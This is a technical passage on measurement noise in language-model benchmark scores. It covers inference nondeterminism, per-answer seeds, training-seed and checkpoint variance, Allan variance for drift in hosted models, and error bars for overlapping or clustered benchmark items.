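Thinking Machines sent the same request about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

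A difference between repeated runs might change a benchmark score if it affects a step in a calculation, but not if it only affects how the model words someone's birthplace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the batch size or the number or version of GPUs can change a model's responses. The effect is largest for reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and so change accuracy.

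*ReasonBENCH* tested the effect of temperature using three strategies on three benchmarks. Scores varied between runs about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. In two of the nine combinations, the scores did not vary at all, so they can't show whether temperature matters. Random token choice can't be the main source of the variation in the other seven. Possible sources include server effects and randomness within the strategies themselves.

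A score still depends on chance even if repeated runs give identical results. Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly at its normal temperature. With a fixed seed, it is either right every time or wrong every time, but another seed might have given the opposite result. Wang adds that a fixed seed reproduces results only for exactly the same model, so it doesn't help when comparing that model with another. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score, so the tester is no longer measuring the system that people use.

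Many providers don't offer these controls. Most of those in *ReasonBENCH* have no seed setting, and hosted models can change over time. Averaging several answers per item is more reliable because it reduces the noise without changing the expected score.

### Shared seeds and shared prompts

The hierarchical model assumes that a checkpoint's answers are independent once we know its chance of success on each item. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested this assumption on five small open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of 12 experiments, a model answered every question in a benchmark 30 to 100 times, with a separate seed for each answer. The benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag and the arithmetic test GSM8K.

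Within one model, knowledge is the same in every run. If two questions tend to be right in the same runs and wrong in the same runs, the cause must therefore be something they share within a run. Ali kept the questions that the model got right between 5% and 95% of the time and calculated the correlation between each pair across runs. The largest eigenvalue of this table of correlations measures the strongest pattern of questions succeeding and failing together. Chance alone produces some correlation, but for large tables of independent answers the eigenvalues stay below a known limit:

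limit = (1 + √(questions / runs))²

Llama-3-8B, with 173 questions and 100 runs, had a largest eigenvalue of 4.97, below the limit of 5.36. None of the 12 experiments exceeded its limit. The number of correct answers per run also varied no more than it would if the answers were independent, so there was no sign of a run shift.

Ali then ran three experiments in which all the questions in a run shared something. In one, they shared a seed. In the other two, they shared the same five example questions at the start of the prompt, with a new set of examples for each run. The table compares these with ordinary runs of the same models on MMLU:

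| Model | What the questions in a run shared | Limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seed | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Example questions | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Nothing | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Example questions | 6.89 | 11.31 |

A shared seed makes the answers to different questions correlated because the software uses the same random numbers for each question. If those numbers favor the letter B, they favor it on every question where the model gives its answer at the same point in the text. The run then scores higher on questions whose correct answer is B and lower on the others. In this experiment the gains and losses cancelled, so the number of correct answers per run varied no more than usual, and a tester could not have detected the problem from the run scores alone.

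Shared examples can also widen the spread of scores. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in its examples, and the variance of its number of correct answers was 1.5 times what it would be if the answers were independent. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, but its runs agreed more on these questions when they shared an example.

The negative result for separate seeds is fairly strong evidence against links that affect many questions. In simulations with Llama-3-8B's 173 questions, the test always detected a correlation of about 0.025 between every pair of right-or-wrong results, which would multiply the variance of the number of correct answers by about five. With Qwen2.5-7B's 43 questions, it detected the same correlation only 47% of the time. The test would usually miss a link among only nine questions. Larger models or agents might also behave differently.

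A shared seed leaves each item's success rate unchanged but makes the answers within a run dependent on each other. The formula rerun noise/N can then give the wrong variance for a run's score, particularly if one letter is the correct answer more often than the others. The items are also no longer exchangeable, because two questions with the same correct letter are more closely linked than two with different ones. Adding a run shift to the equation would not solve this, because a run shift moves all items in the same direction, while a shared seed helps some and hurts others.

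The fix is to give every answer its own seed, as Ali recommends. A script can calculate each seed from the run and item numbers, which keeps the results as repeatable as the server allows. Sending the same seed with every request creates the links that Ali found. The tester can also draw a new set of example questions for each answer. If all the items in a run have to share a set, the prompt becomes a facet with its own variance component, which takes several different prompts to estimate.

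## Training seeds, checkpoints and drift over time

A training seed can shift a model's results on many items together, because one set of weights produces all the answers. If a training run happens to leave a model slightly better at following the question format, the model will do better on every item where the format matters.

How much this affects a score depends on the covariance between items. Suppose a laboratory trained the same model with many different seeds and recorded every item's result each time. The variance of an N-item score across the seeds would be:

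variance of the score = average variance of an item / N + average covariance between two items × (N − 1)/N

As with a run shift, adding items shrinks the first term but leaves the second almost unchanged. For example, if the average variance is 0.05 and the average covariance is 0.0001, the correlation between two items is only 0.002, far too weak to notice in any one pair. Even so, the standard deviation of the score would stay above 1 point however many items were added. The training-seed and checkpoint terms in the hierarchical model represent this covariance.

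A tester can still apply the item-by-item formula for rerun noise to training seeds. But as Wang explains, the result is the variance the score would have if a different newly trained model answered each question.

A benchmark with many questions can still be noisy. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) generated about 30,000 multiple-choice questions with AutoBencher, which uses a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles. Scores on this benchmark varied more from one checkpoint to the next, relative to their average, than scores on any of the smaller benchmarks in the comparison. Even a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave steadier scores.

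### How far training seeds move scores

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early large-scale measurement of how benchmark scores vary with the training seed. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They saved 21 checkpoints of each model, calculated the standard deviation of scores across the ten seeds at each checkpoint, and averaged the 21 results.

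Their figures can show whether the seeds shifted many items together. If the items varied independently between seeds, the standard deviation of the score could be at most √(p × (1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of items. This is also the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so dividing the 95% intervals that Madaan and colleagues report by 1.96 gives the limit:

| Benchmark | Items | Limit if items are independent | Standard deviation between seeds |
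|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.37 points | 0.57 points |
| MMLU, choosing a text | 14,042 | 0.40 points | 0.22 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.55 points | 0.87 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.14 points | 0.23 points |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.53 points | 0.60 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 points | 0.21 points |

On MMLU with letters, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, the standard deviation was about 1.6 times the limit. With ten seeds, chance would produce such a ratio at a single checkpoint only about 1% of the time, so scores on some items must have risen and fallen together. On Natural Questions, the standard deviation is too close to its limit to tell. A value below the limit doesn't show that items are independent, because independent items reach the limit only if they are all equally likely to be answered correctly.

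The two MMLU rows suggest one cause of the spread between seeds. The models were still close to guessing when they had to choose among the letters A to D. Models trained with different seeds probably favored different letters, which raised or lowered their scores on all the questions with those answers. When the models instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, letter preferences could not affect the scores, and the spread fell by more than half.

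Wang also applied the paired significance test to models that differ only in their training seed. If the seed made no difference to ability, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than that on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, and lower on HellaSwag.

The difference between two seeds has a standard deviation √2 times the table's figure for one seed, which is 0.85 points on Natural Questions and 0.30 on HellaSwag. The paired test's standard error, by Wang's rule of thumb, is about 0.53 points on Natural Questions and 0.47 on HellaSwag. The variation between seeds is therefore larger than the test's standard error on Natural Questions and smaller on HellaSwag. A laboratory that relied on the paired test alone would sometimes mistake a lucky seed for a better training recipe on Natural Questions, but seldom on HellaSwag.

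### Noisy items and steady scores

HellaSwag's steadiness may seem surprising, because its individual items are unusually sensitive to the training seed. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* measured this sensitivity with the Pythia panel, in which eight seeds of a model with 410 million parameters each have ten checkpoints. For each item, it compares the seeds only at the same checkpoint:

seed variance of an item = Σ (result − average over the eight seeds at that checkpoint)² / (80 − 10)

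The sum is divided by 70 rather than 80 because the ten checkpoint averages are calculated from the same 80 results. This method keeps improvement during training out of the estimate, but it assumes that the seed variance stays about the same throughout training. That assumption fits Madaan and colleagues' observation that the spread between seeds changed little as their models improved.

| Benchmark | Median standard deviation of an item across seeds |
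|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.26 |
| PIQA | 0.21 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.18 |
| MathQA | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.07 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.07 |

Part of the contrast arises because right-or-wrong results vary most when accuracy is near half, and the model got about half of the HellaSwag items right but only about a sixth of the MMLU items. When this is adjusted for, HellaSwag items still varied about three times as much as MMLU items.

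If typical HellaSwag items flipped independently, the score over all 10,042 items would have a standard deviation of only 0.26/√10,042, or 0.26 percentage points. Madaan and colleagues found a similar value, 0.21 points, though with different models. On MMLU, individual items vary much less, but they can still produce a larger spread in the score if they move together. A tester who wants to know how much a training seed matters for a ranking therefore needs the spread of whole scores, which can't be derived from the average item variance.

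Eight seeds are also too few to identify which items are noisy. One item placed 10,101 of about 20,000 in the panel's noise ranking, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from 1,029 to 12,391.

### Late checkpoints as a cheaper measure

Training a model several times just to measure the noise takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to train 20 models with about one billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Ten of the models differed in their initial weights and ten in the order of their training data. The researchers wanted to find out whether the variation between late checkpoints of a single run, which requires no extra training, could replace the variation between runs as a measure of noise.

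For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores, divided by the average score. They then compared this late-checkpoint noise with three other measures of noise across the benchmarks:

| Other measure of noise | R² with late-checkpoint noise |
|---|---|
| Spread between seeds for the initial weights | 0.82 |
| Spread between data orders | 0.86 |
| Movement between checkpoints over the whole run | 0.95 |

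An R² of 0.82 means that late-checkpoint noise predicts 82% of the variation between benchmarks in seed noise. A benchmark whose scores vary a lot between late checkpoints is therefore likely to vary a lot between training seeds too. But the two kinds of noise need not be equally large, since the R² would be the same if seed noise were always three times the checkpoint noise. A tester who uses the late-checkpoint figure directly in an error bar for a training recipe assumes the two are equal.

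Benchmark size could also explain part of the correlation. Both measures include flips of individual answers, which average out less on short benchmarks. A short benchmark would therefore look noisy on both measures even if its shared shifts were unrelated.

Heineman and colleagues use late-checkpoint noise to judge which benchmarks are useful for choosing training data. They define:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar amounts of computing

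noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints / average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Among their small models, for example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054. But the noise was about 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so the signal-to-noise ratios were about 6 and 14.

The test of this ratio used models trained on 25 collections of text. A developer often trains a small model on each collection and chooses the one whose small model scores best, hoping it will also produce the best large model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that the small and large models rank in the same order, so guessing would give 50%. When scores from models with 60 to 750 million parameters were used to predict the order of models with about one billion, the correlation between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision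 accuracy was 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

The signal-to-noise ratio is related to the generalisability coefficient but is on a different scale. The gap between the best and worst of 25 normally distributed scores averages 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio of 10 means that the scores have a standard deviation about 2.5 times that of the noise and a variance about 6.5 times as large. Noise is then about one part in 6.5 of the score variance, which gives a coefficient of about 0.85. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for CommonsenseQA and 0.9 for MMLU. These values are probably too high for comparing recipes because the calculation counts only checkpoint noise as error, so it includes chance differences between training seeds as real differences between recipes. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of models, so ratios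 from groups of different sizes are not comparable.

### Averaging checkpoints and changing the measure

A tester can reduce checkpoint noise by averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues tested this by using 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models on the average of 30 benchmarks. Averaging checkpoints for both sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging only the small models' checkpoints raised it to 70.7%, and averaging only the large models' raised it to 69.5%.

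Twenty-five collections form 300 pairs, so the modest gain of 2.4 percentage points puts about seven more pairs in the right order. On individual benchmarks the changes were mostly smaller, and decision accuracy fell slightly on five of the 16 knowledge benchmarks in the main results. Averaging helped more consistently when a developer wanted to stop training early and predict which model would end up ahead. At almost any point in training, a moving average of the scores predicted the final order better than the latest score did.

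Changing what the benchmark measures can have a larger effect. Small models solve so few programming or mathematics problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues instead measured how improbable the correct answer is under the model, in bits per byte. On the programming benchmark MBPP, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68% to 95%. On GSM8K, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. However, decision accuracy compares the rankings of small and large models on the same measure. The higher figures show that rankings by bits per byte are stable across model sizes, but a developer still has to check that they match rankings by problems solved.

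In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) obtained steadier training curves by matching the items to each checkpoint's ability. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 102 language models. After each answer, their software estimates the checkpoint's ability and picks the most informative next item. This is usually an item with high discrimination that the checkpoint has about a 50% chance of getting right. Early checkpoints therefore get easier items than later ones.

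They tested the method on training runs of six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. To measure unsteadiness, they added up all the rises and falls in a training curve and divided the sum by the net change from start to finish. A curve that only rises scores about 1. The averages over six benchmarks were:

| Method | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 19.8 | 10.2 |
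| Random items, estimated ability | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, estimated ability | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of items, since switching from percentages to estimated ability made little difference. This helps settle a disagreement about using item response theory to reduce variance, which Madaan and colleagues had advised against. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that earlier methods based on the theory, which give every model the same selected items, can make training curves less steady. One of these methods scored 30.5 on 100 items.

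Choosing better items makes the measurement of each checkpoint more precise, but it can't remove real differences in ability between training seeds.

### Why checkpoints are not exchangeable

The hierarchical model treats the checkpoints of a training run as exchangeable, but they come in a fixed order. Later checkpoints tend to be better, and neighbouring ones tend to be similar because little training separates them. These two patterns distort the estimated checkpoint variance in opposite directions.

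The upward trend makes the variance look too large. Suppose five evenly spaced checkpoints score 60, 62, 61, 64 and 63 points. Their standard deviation is 1.6 points, but part of it is ordinary progress. Detrending removes that part by fitting a straight line, which rises by 0.8 points per checkpoint, and measuring the scores' distances from it. The standard deviation around the line is 1.1 points. This calculation divides the sum of the squared distances by 5 − 2 because the line's slope and intercept are both estimated from the scores.

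Heineman and colleagues detrend differently when they measure movement over a whole training run. They take the average size of the change between checkpoints and subtract the average net gain per step. In the example, the changes have sizes of 2, 1, 3 and 1 points and the total net gain is 3, so the result is 7/4 − 3/4 = 1 point. A curve that only rises would give zero. They don't correct their late-checkpoint noise measure this way, so it includes any improvement during those checkpoints.

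The resemblance between neighbours has the opposite effect, making the variance look too small. A simple model for it is a first-order autoregression:

checkpoint effect = φ × previous checkpoint effect + new random part

With φ = 0.8, neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, checkpoints two places apart 0.64, and so on. If each checkpoint effect has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of five independent checkpoints would have a standard deviation of 0.45 points. For five neighbouring checkpoints it is 0.85 points, only slightly better than the 1 point for a single checkpoint. The tester would probably not notice, because the five scores would typically have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. Dividing that by √5 gives an apparent standard error of 0.26 points, less than a third of the true value.

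The tester can add the autoregression to the hierarchical model, but estimating φ reliably takes dozens of checkpoints. Spacing the checkpoints further apart is simpler. If φ is 0.8 for checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, the correlation falls to 0.11 for checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. Wider spacing leaves more of the trend in the data, so the tester often needs to detrend the data too.

Heineman and colleagues' guidance on how many checkpoints to use assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed. They checked it by drawing subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. On most benchmarks, 20 checkpoints nearly always gave a standard deviation within 20% of the value from all 30. On MMLU they did so only 54% of the time, and five or ten checkpoints almost never did. One outlying checkpoint would explain this, since subsets without it would understate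 the standard deviation and small subsets with it would overstate it. A plot of the scores would reveal such an outlier. The subsets also mix early and late checkpoints from the 30, so the check can't show how well five consecutive ones would do.

None of these corrections removes luck from the training seed, which all checkpoints of a run share. If a tester trains R models per recipe and averages C well-spaced checkpoints of each, the variance from training is:

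variance from training = (training seed + checkpoint / C) / R

If seed and checkpoint variation each have a standard deviation of 1 point, a score from a single training run has a standard error of at least 1 point, however many checkpoints the tester averages. Averaging three runs with one checkpoint each reduces the standard error to √(2/3), or about 0.82 points.

### Allan variance and hosted models

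A hosted model can drift between test days because the provider may update the weights, the hidden instructions or the software that runs the model. Testing on more items on the same day won't average out such a change.

Sensor engineers have a standard tool for separating slow drift from ordinary scatter, the Allan variance. Xu, Guerrier and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of the Allan Variance for Constant-Mean Non-Stationary Processes*, describe how to calculate it. The engineer divides a series of readings into successive blocks of n readings and averages each block:

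Allan variance for blocks of n = ½ × mean of (average of a block − average of the block before it)²

The formula includes a factor of one half because the difference between two independent readings has twice the variance of one reading. For independent readings and n = 1, the formula therefore gives the ordinary variance. Xu and colleagues mostly use overlapping blocks, which give more precise estimates from the same data.

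The Allan deviation is the square root of the Allan variance. Engineers plot it against block length with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that the slope indicates the kind of noise:

| Kind of variation | What it would mean for daily benchmark runs | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Independent chance each day | −1/2 |
| Bias instability | A level that wanders but does not move ever further away | 0 |
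| Random walk | A level that takes a random step each day and keeps it | +1/2 |
| Ramp | A steady rise or fall | +1 |

White noise has a slope of −1/2 because averaging n independent readings divides their standard deviation by √n. On a ramp, the averages of two successive n-day blocks differ by n days of change, so the deviation grows in proportion to n. Bias instability has a slope of 0 only over a certain range of block lengths.

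In *Noise modeling and analysis of an IMU-based attitude sensor*, Nirmal, Sreejith and colleagues (2016) used the method on a motion sensor for small telescopes carried by balloons. They kept the sensor still on a laboratory table, so any variation in its readings came from the sensor itself. The slopes for its six channels were between −0.47 and −0.54, close to the −1/2 of white noise. For some channels the slope changed to +1/2 at long block lengths, which indicated drift.

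An invented example shows how this would work for a hosted model. A tester runs the same benchmark once a day for 16 days and gets these scores:

71, 69, 70, 72, 70, 68, 69, 71, 70, 68, 67, 69, 69, 67, 66, 68

| Days per block | Block averages | Allan variance | Allan deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daily scores | 1.37 | 1.17 points |
| 2 | 70, 71, 69, 70, 69, 68, 68, 67 | 0.64 | 0.80 points |
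| 4 | 70.5, 69.5, 68.5, 67.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 points |
| 8 | 70, 68 | 2.00 | 1.41 points |

For example, each four-day average is 1 point below the one before, so the Allan variance for four-day blocks is ½ × 1² = 0.5. When the block length increases from one day to two, the Allan deviation falls with a log-log slope of about −1/2, which indicates that most of the variation comes from chance in the answers. From four days to eight, the deviation doubles, giving the slope of +1 expected from a steady decline. Averaging over more than about four days therefore doesn't bring successive averages closer together.

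The model's daily scores averaged 70 over the first eight days and 68 over the last eight. The usual standard error would miss this drop because it treats the days as independent draws around a fixed level. All 16 scores average 69 with a standard deviation of 1.63, so the standard error is 1.63/√16 = 0.41 points. With daily noise of 1.17 points, the difference between two eight-day averages would have a standard error of 0.58 points, so a drop of 2 points is unlikely to be chance.

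Slower drift takes much longer to find. In the earlier example with 500 items, rerun noise gave one run's score a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Suppose the model's true accuracy also takes a random step each day, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The Allan variance is then approximately:

Allan variance for blocks of n days ≈ 1.4²/n + 0.1² × n/3

The two terms are equal at about 24 days, where the deviation reaches its minimum of 0.40 points. Nirmal and colleagues used block lengths up to at least a tenth of their series. A tester who did the same would need about 240 daily runs to see the minimum, and the provider may replace the model before then.

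Even undetected drift can affect a ranking. If the tester runs system A today and system B 60 days later, the random steps in that time add an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √60, or 0.8 points, to a comparison of the two systems as they are today. Testing both systems on the same days cancels this error, but giving them the same items does not.

### Where the comparison with sensors fails

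A resting sensor has a constant input, but a model in training is supposed to improve. If it improves steadily, the Allan deviation of its checkpoint scores will eventually rise with a slope near +1. The tester would have to remove the trend from the scores before calculating it, and the result would then depend on the shape of the trend they chose. Allan deviation is better suited to repeated tests of a finished model.

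Changes to a hosted model are also often sudden. If a provider replaces a model on a single day, the Allan variance spreads the effect over the whole series and doesn't show when it happened, so a plot of the daily scores would be more useful. If replacements are frequent, the scores stay around one level for a while and then jump to another. Xu and colleagues studied a process of this kind, in which a random value stays constant for ten readings and is then replaced by a new one. Engineers often approximate its Allan variance with that of a first-order autoregression, but in Xu and colleagues' simulations the approximation fitted well only at some block lengths.

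The Allan variance can also miss a change in the amount of noise. Xu and colleagues simulated 1,000 independent readings whose variance rose steadily from 1 to 1,000. The Allan variance was the same as for constant white noise with the average variance. If a provider changed its software so that a model's answers became much less consistent, but equally accurate on average, the Allan variance would be the same as if the noise had been moderate throughout. Running each item several times a day would reveal the change, because the tester could estimate the rerun noise separately for each day.

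A score can drift even if the model hasn't changed. An agent's tasks may depend on websites that change, or the answers may be graded by a hosted language model, which can also change. The tester can check for this by running an open-weight model with fixed weights and software on the same days. If its scores drift too, the test is probably the cause.

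## When items or systems are related to one another

Checkpoints of one training run are not exchangeable because they come in a fixed order. Items and systems often aren't either, because some of them are related. Two benchmarks can contain the same question, a hundred problems can be variants of ten originals, and two entries on a leaderboard can be fine-tuned versions of one model. A tester who treats related items as separate draws counts some of the evidence more than once, which makes the error bars too narrow. Related systems mainly distort estimates made from the systems as a group, such as how hard an item is.

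### Benchmarks that share items

Many leaderboards average several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have n items each, m of which appear in both, and the score on one item has variance v. In the average of the two benchmark scores, each shared item has a weight of 1/n, and each of the 2(n − m) other items has a weight of 1/(2n). The variance of a weighted sum of independent items is v times the sum of the squared weights:

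variance of the average = v × (2(n − m)/(4n²) + m/n²) = (v/2n) × (1 + m/n)

If two benchmarks with n items each have no items in common, their average score has variance v/(2n), where v is the variance of a single item's score. If they share half their items, the variance is 50% larger. If they share all of them, it is v/n, so adding the second benchmark does not reduce the variance.

The formula assumes that the tester uses one answer to a shared item in both scores. If the system answers the item again for each benchmark, the rerun noise is new each time, and only the rest of the variance counts twice. In the worked example, the interaction variance was 0.03 and the rerun noise 0.10. For two systems and two 500-item benchmarks without overlap, the difference in average score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points from these two sources. With 250 shared items, it rises to 2.0 points if the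 tester reuses the answers, but only to 1.7 points if the systems answer again.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) documents an overlap between two of the eight benchmarks that the OpenVLM Leaderboard averages by default to rank models that interpret images. MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at an image, has 1,500 items, and 345 of them come from MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. For example, one question about a timetable appears with the same four choices as item 404 in MathVista and item 399 in MMStar, so a model that answers it correctly gets credit twice.

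The remedy is to give each item one identity across all benchmarks. In the hierarchical model, the timetable question then has one item effect and one interaction with each system, wherever it appears. The tester can also count each item only once in the score, which leaves 2n − m items with equal weights. The table gives the variance of the result as a multiple of v/n:

| Share of items in common | If the tester ignores the overlap | Average of the two benchmarks | Each item counted once |
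|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting each item once reduces the variance a little but also changes how much each benchmark contributes to the total. Leaderboard maintainers who want to weight benchmarks equally can keep doing so and use the formula above for the error bars.

Finding shared items requires access to the items themselves. A program can find exact copies by comparing the texts. For near-copies, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) represents each item's content as a list of numbers and reports the share of one benchmark's items that have a close neighbour in another. The tester has to choose a threshold for "close", and the paper shows results for three.

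Often only the benchmark totals are public, so Lin and Lin give less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of many others. They tested this on developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, adding four exact copies of one benchmark at a time. When every entry had equal weight, the copies moved each model by 1.95 places on average. With the new weights, the average was 0.63 places, though one model still moved 44 places.

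Similarity between descriptions is a poor predictor of whether two subtasks share questions. Lin and Lin searched for reused questions among pairs of related subtasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They ranked the pairs by how similar the two descriptions were. The average precision, which is 1 if all the pairs that share questions come first, was 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for a random order.

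A second measurement of the same benchmark can give that benchmark too much weight. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of 13 of the benchmarks in the collection. Adding its scores as separate entries raised the combined weight of those 13 benchmarks from 33.8% to 44.1% of the total. The new scores help average out some rerun noise, but they add few new questions, if any. Lin and Lin propose keeping all the scores and dividing each benchmark's weight equally among its measurements.

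Benchmarks can rank systems almost identically without sharing any items. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks) across 4,576 open-weight models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and calls such scores redundant. They are redundant for identifying what kinds of ability the models have, but if the benchmarks use different items, their sampling errors are still independent, so averaging the two scores makes the ranking more precise.

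### Items from a common source

Items can be related without being copies. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a programming benchmark may take dozens of tasks from one repository (the collected code of a software project). Suppose a test has R sources with V items each, and the correlation between two items from one source is ρ. Each source contributes V variances of v and V(V − 1) covariances of ρv, so the variance of the score is:

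R × (V × v + V × (V − 1) × ρ × v) / (R × V)² = (v / (R × V)) × (1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

The last factor is the design effect, which also applies to repeated answers to one item. Even a weak correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of safety tests that generate 25 prompts from each template. If the correlation within a template is ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

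As V grows, the variance approaches ρv/R. Beyond that point, only more sources can make the score more precise.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small mathematics model answered variants of 250 templates, and Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from these results. All the sets had the same mix of difficulty levels, but they used different numbers of templates:

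| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Coverage is how often the interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems. The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula treats all 100 problems as independent.

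About three quarters of the variance in success rates lay between templates (ρ = 0.74). The design effect for ten variants is then 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, which should multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas a set of 100 uses a large share of those available. In Qiu's held-out data, for example, a set included 40 of the 85 easiest templates. Such sets overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than those of entirely new sets. After correcting for this overlap, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49 from a pilot study, and the measured ratio was 3.52.

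The right ratio depends on the claim. A tester who wants to know how the model would do on new templates should widen the ordinary interval by a factor of 2.8. The ratio of 3.5 compares two ways of sampling this pool.

Repositories matter far less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 of them. Across 129 submitted systems, the median share of variance between repositories was 0.034. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for a random set of 40 tasks and 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Much of the between-repository share arises because some repositories have harder tasks, and it fell to 0.012 when Qiu adjusted for task difficulty.

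The correlation still matters for the full benchmark, which has about 42 tasks per repository. By the same formula, the design effect would be about 2.4, so a claim about how well one system would do on new repositories needs an interval at least one and a half times as wide as the ordinary one.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions. They account for the correlation without a separate estimate of ρ. The tester subtracts the average score from each item's score, adds up these deviations within each group, and squares the group totals:

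clustered standard error = √(sum of squared group totals) / n

Suppose a test has two questions on each of two passages, and a system gets both questions right on the first passage and both wrong on the second. The average is 0.5, so the deviations from it are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These sum to 1 for the first passage and −1 for the second, and the standard error clustered by passage is √2/4 = 0.35. Treating each question as its own group gives √(4 × 0.25)/4 = 0.25. The larger value is correct here because the four questions provide only as much information as two would.

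Miller reports both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates each mathematics problem into several languages. The last column gives the value of ρ that would produce the increase if all groups were equally large:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied ρ |
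|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 0.1 |

These benchmarks have hundreds of groups. With only a few groups, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, because the tester has to estimate the variation between groups from those few. Qiu found this problem with the bootstrap that resamples whole sources, which is based on the same idea. Its coverage fell to 85% on GSM-Symbolic with ten templates. On SWE-bench, it was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since resampling a single repository always returns the same tasks.

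Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier systems' results, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to about 93% for ten templates and about 94% for a single repository. However, coverage for ten templates was only 76% when the score was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

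The pilot data must come from different sources than the data used to check it. GSM-Symbolic has three difficulty levels, and templates at different levels often come from the same original question. Qiu first divided the templates into a pilot and a test set within each level, so most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test set at another level. Dividing by original question instead hardly changed the results for ordinary accuracy. But for success in 16 attempts, the estimate of ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and the coverage for ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Some of this drop may be because the new pilot had fewer distinct questions.

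### Grouped items in a comparison

When two systems are compared, the relevant correlation is between their score differences on different items. If the questions on one passage are hard for both systems, that shared difficulty cancels out in the differences. Miller gives a paired version of the clustered standard error, calculated from these differences. Grouping questions by passage then affects the standard error only if one system's lead varies between passages.

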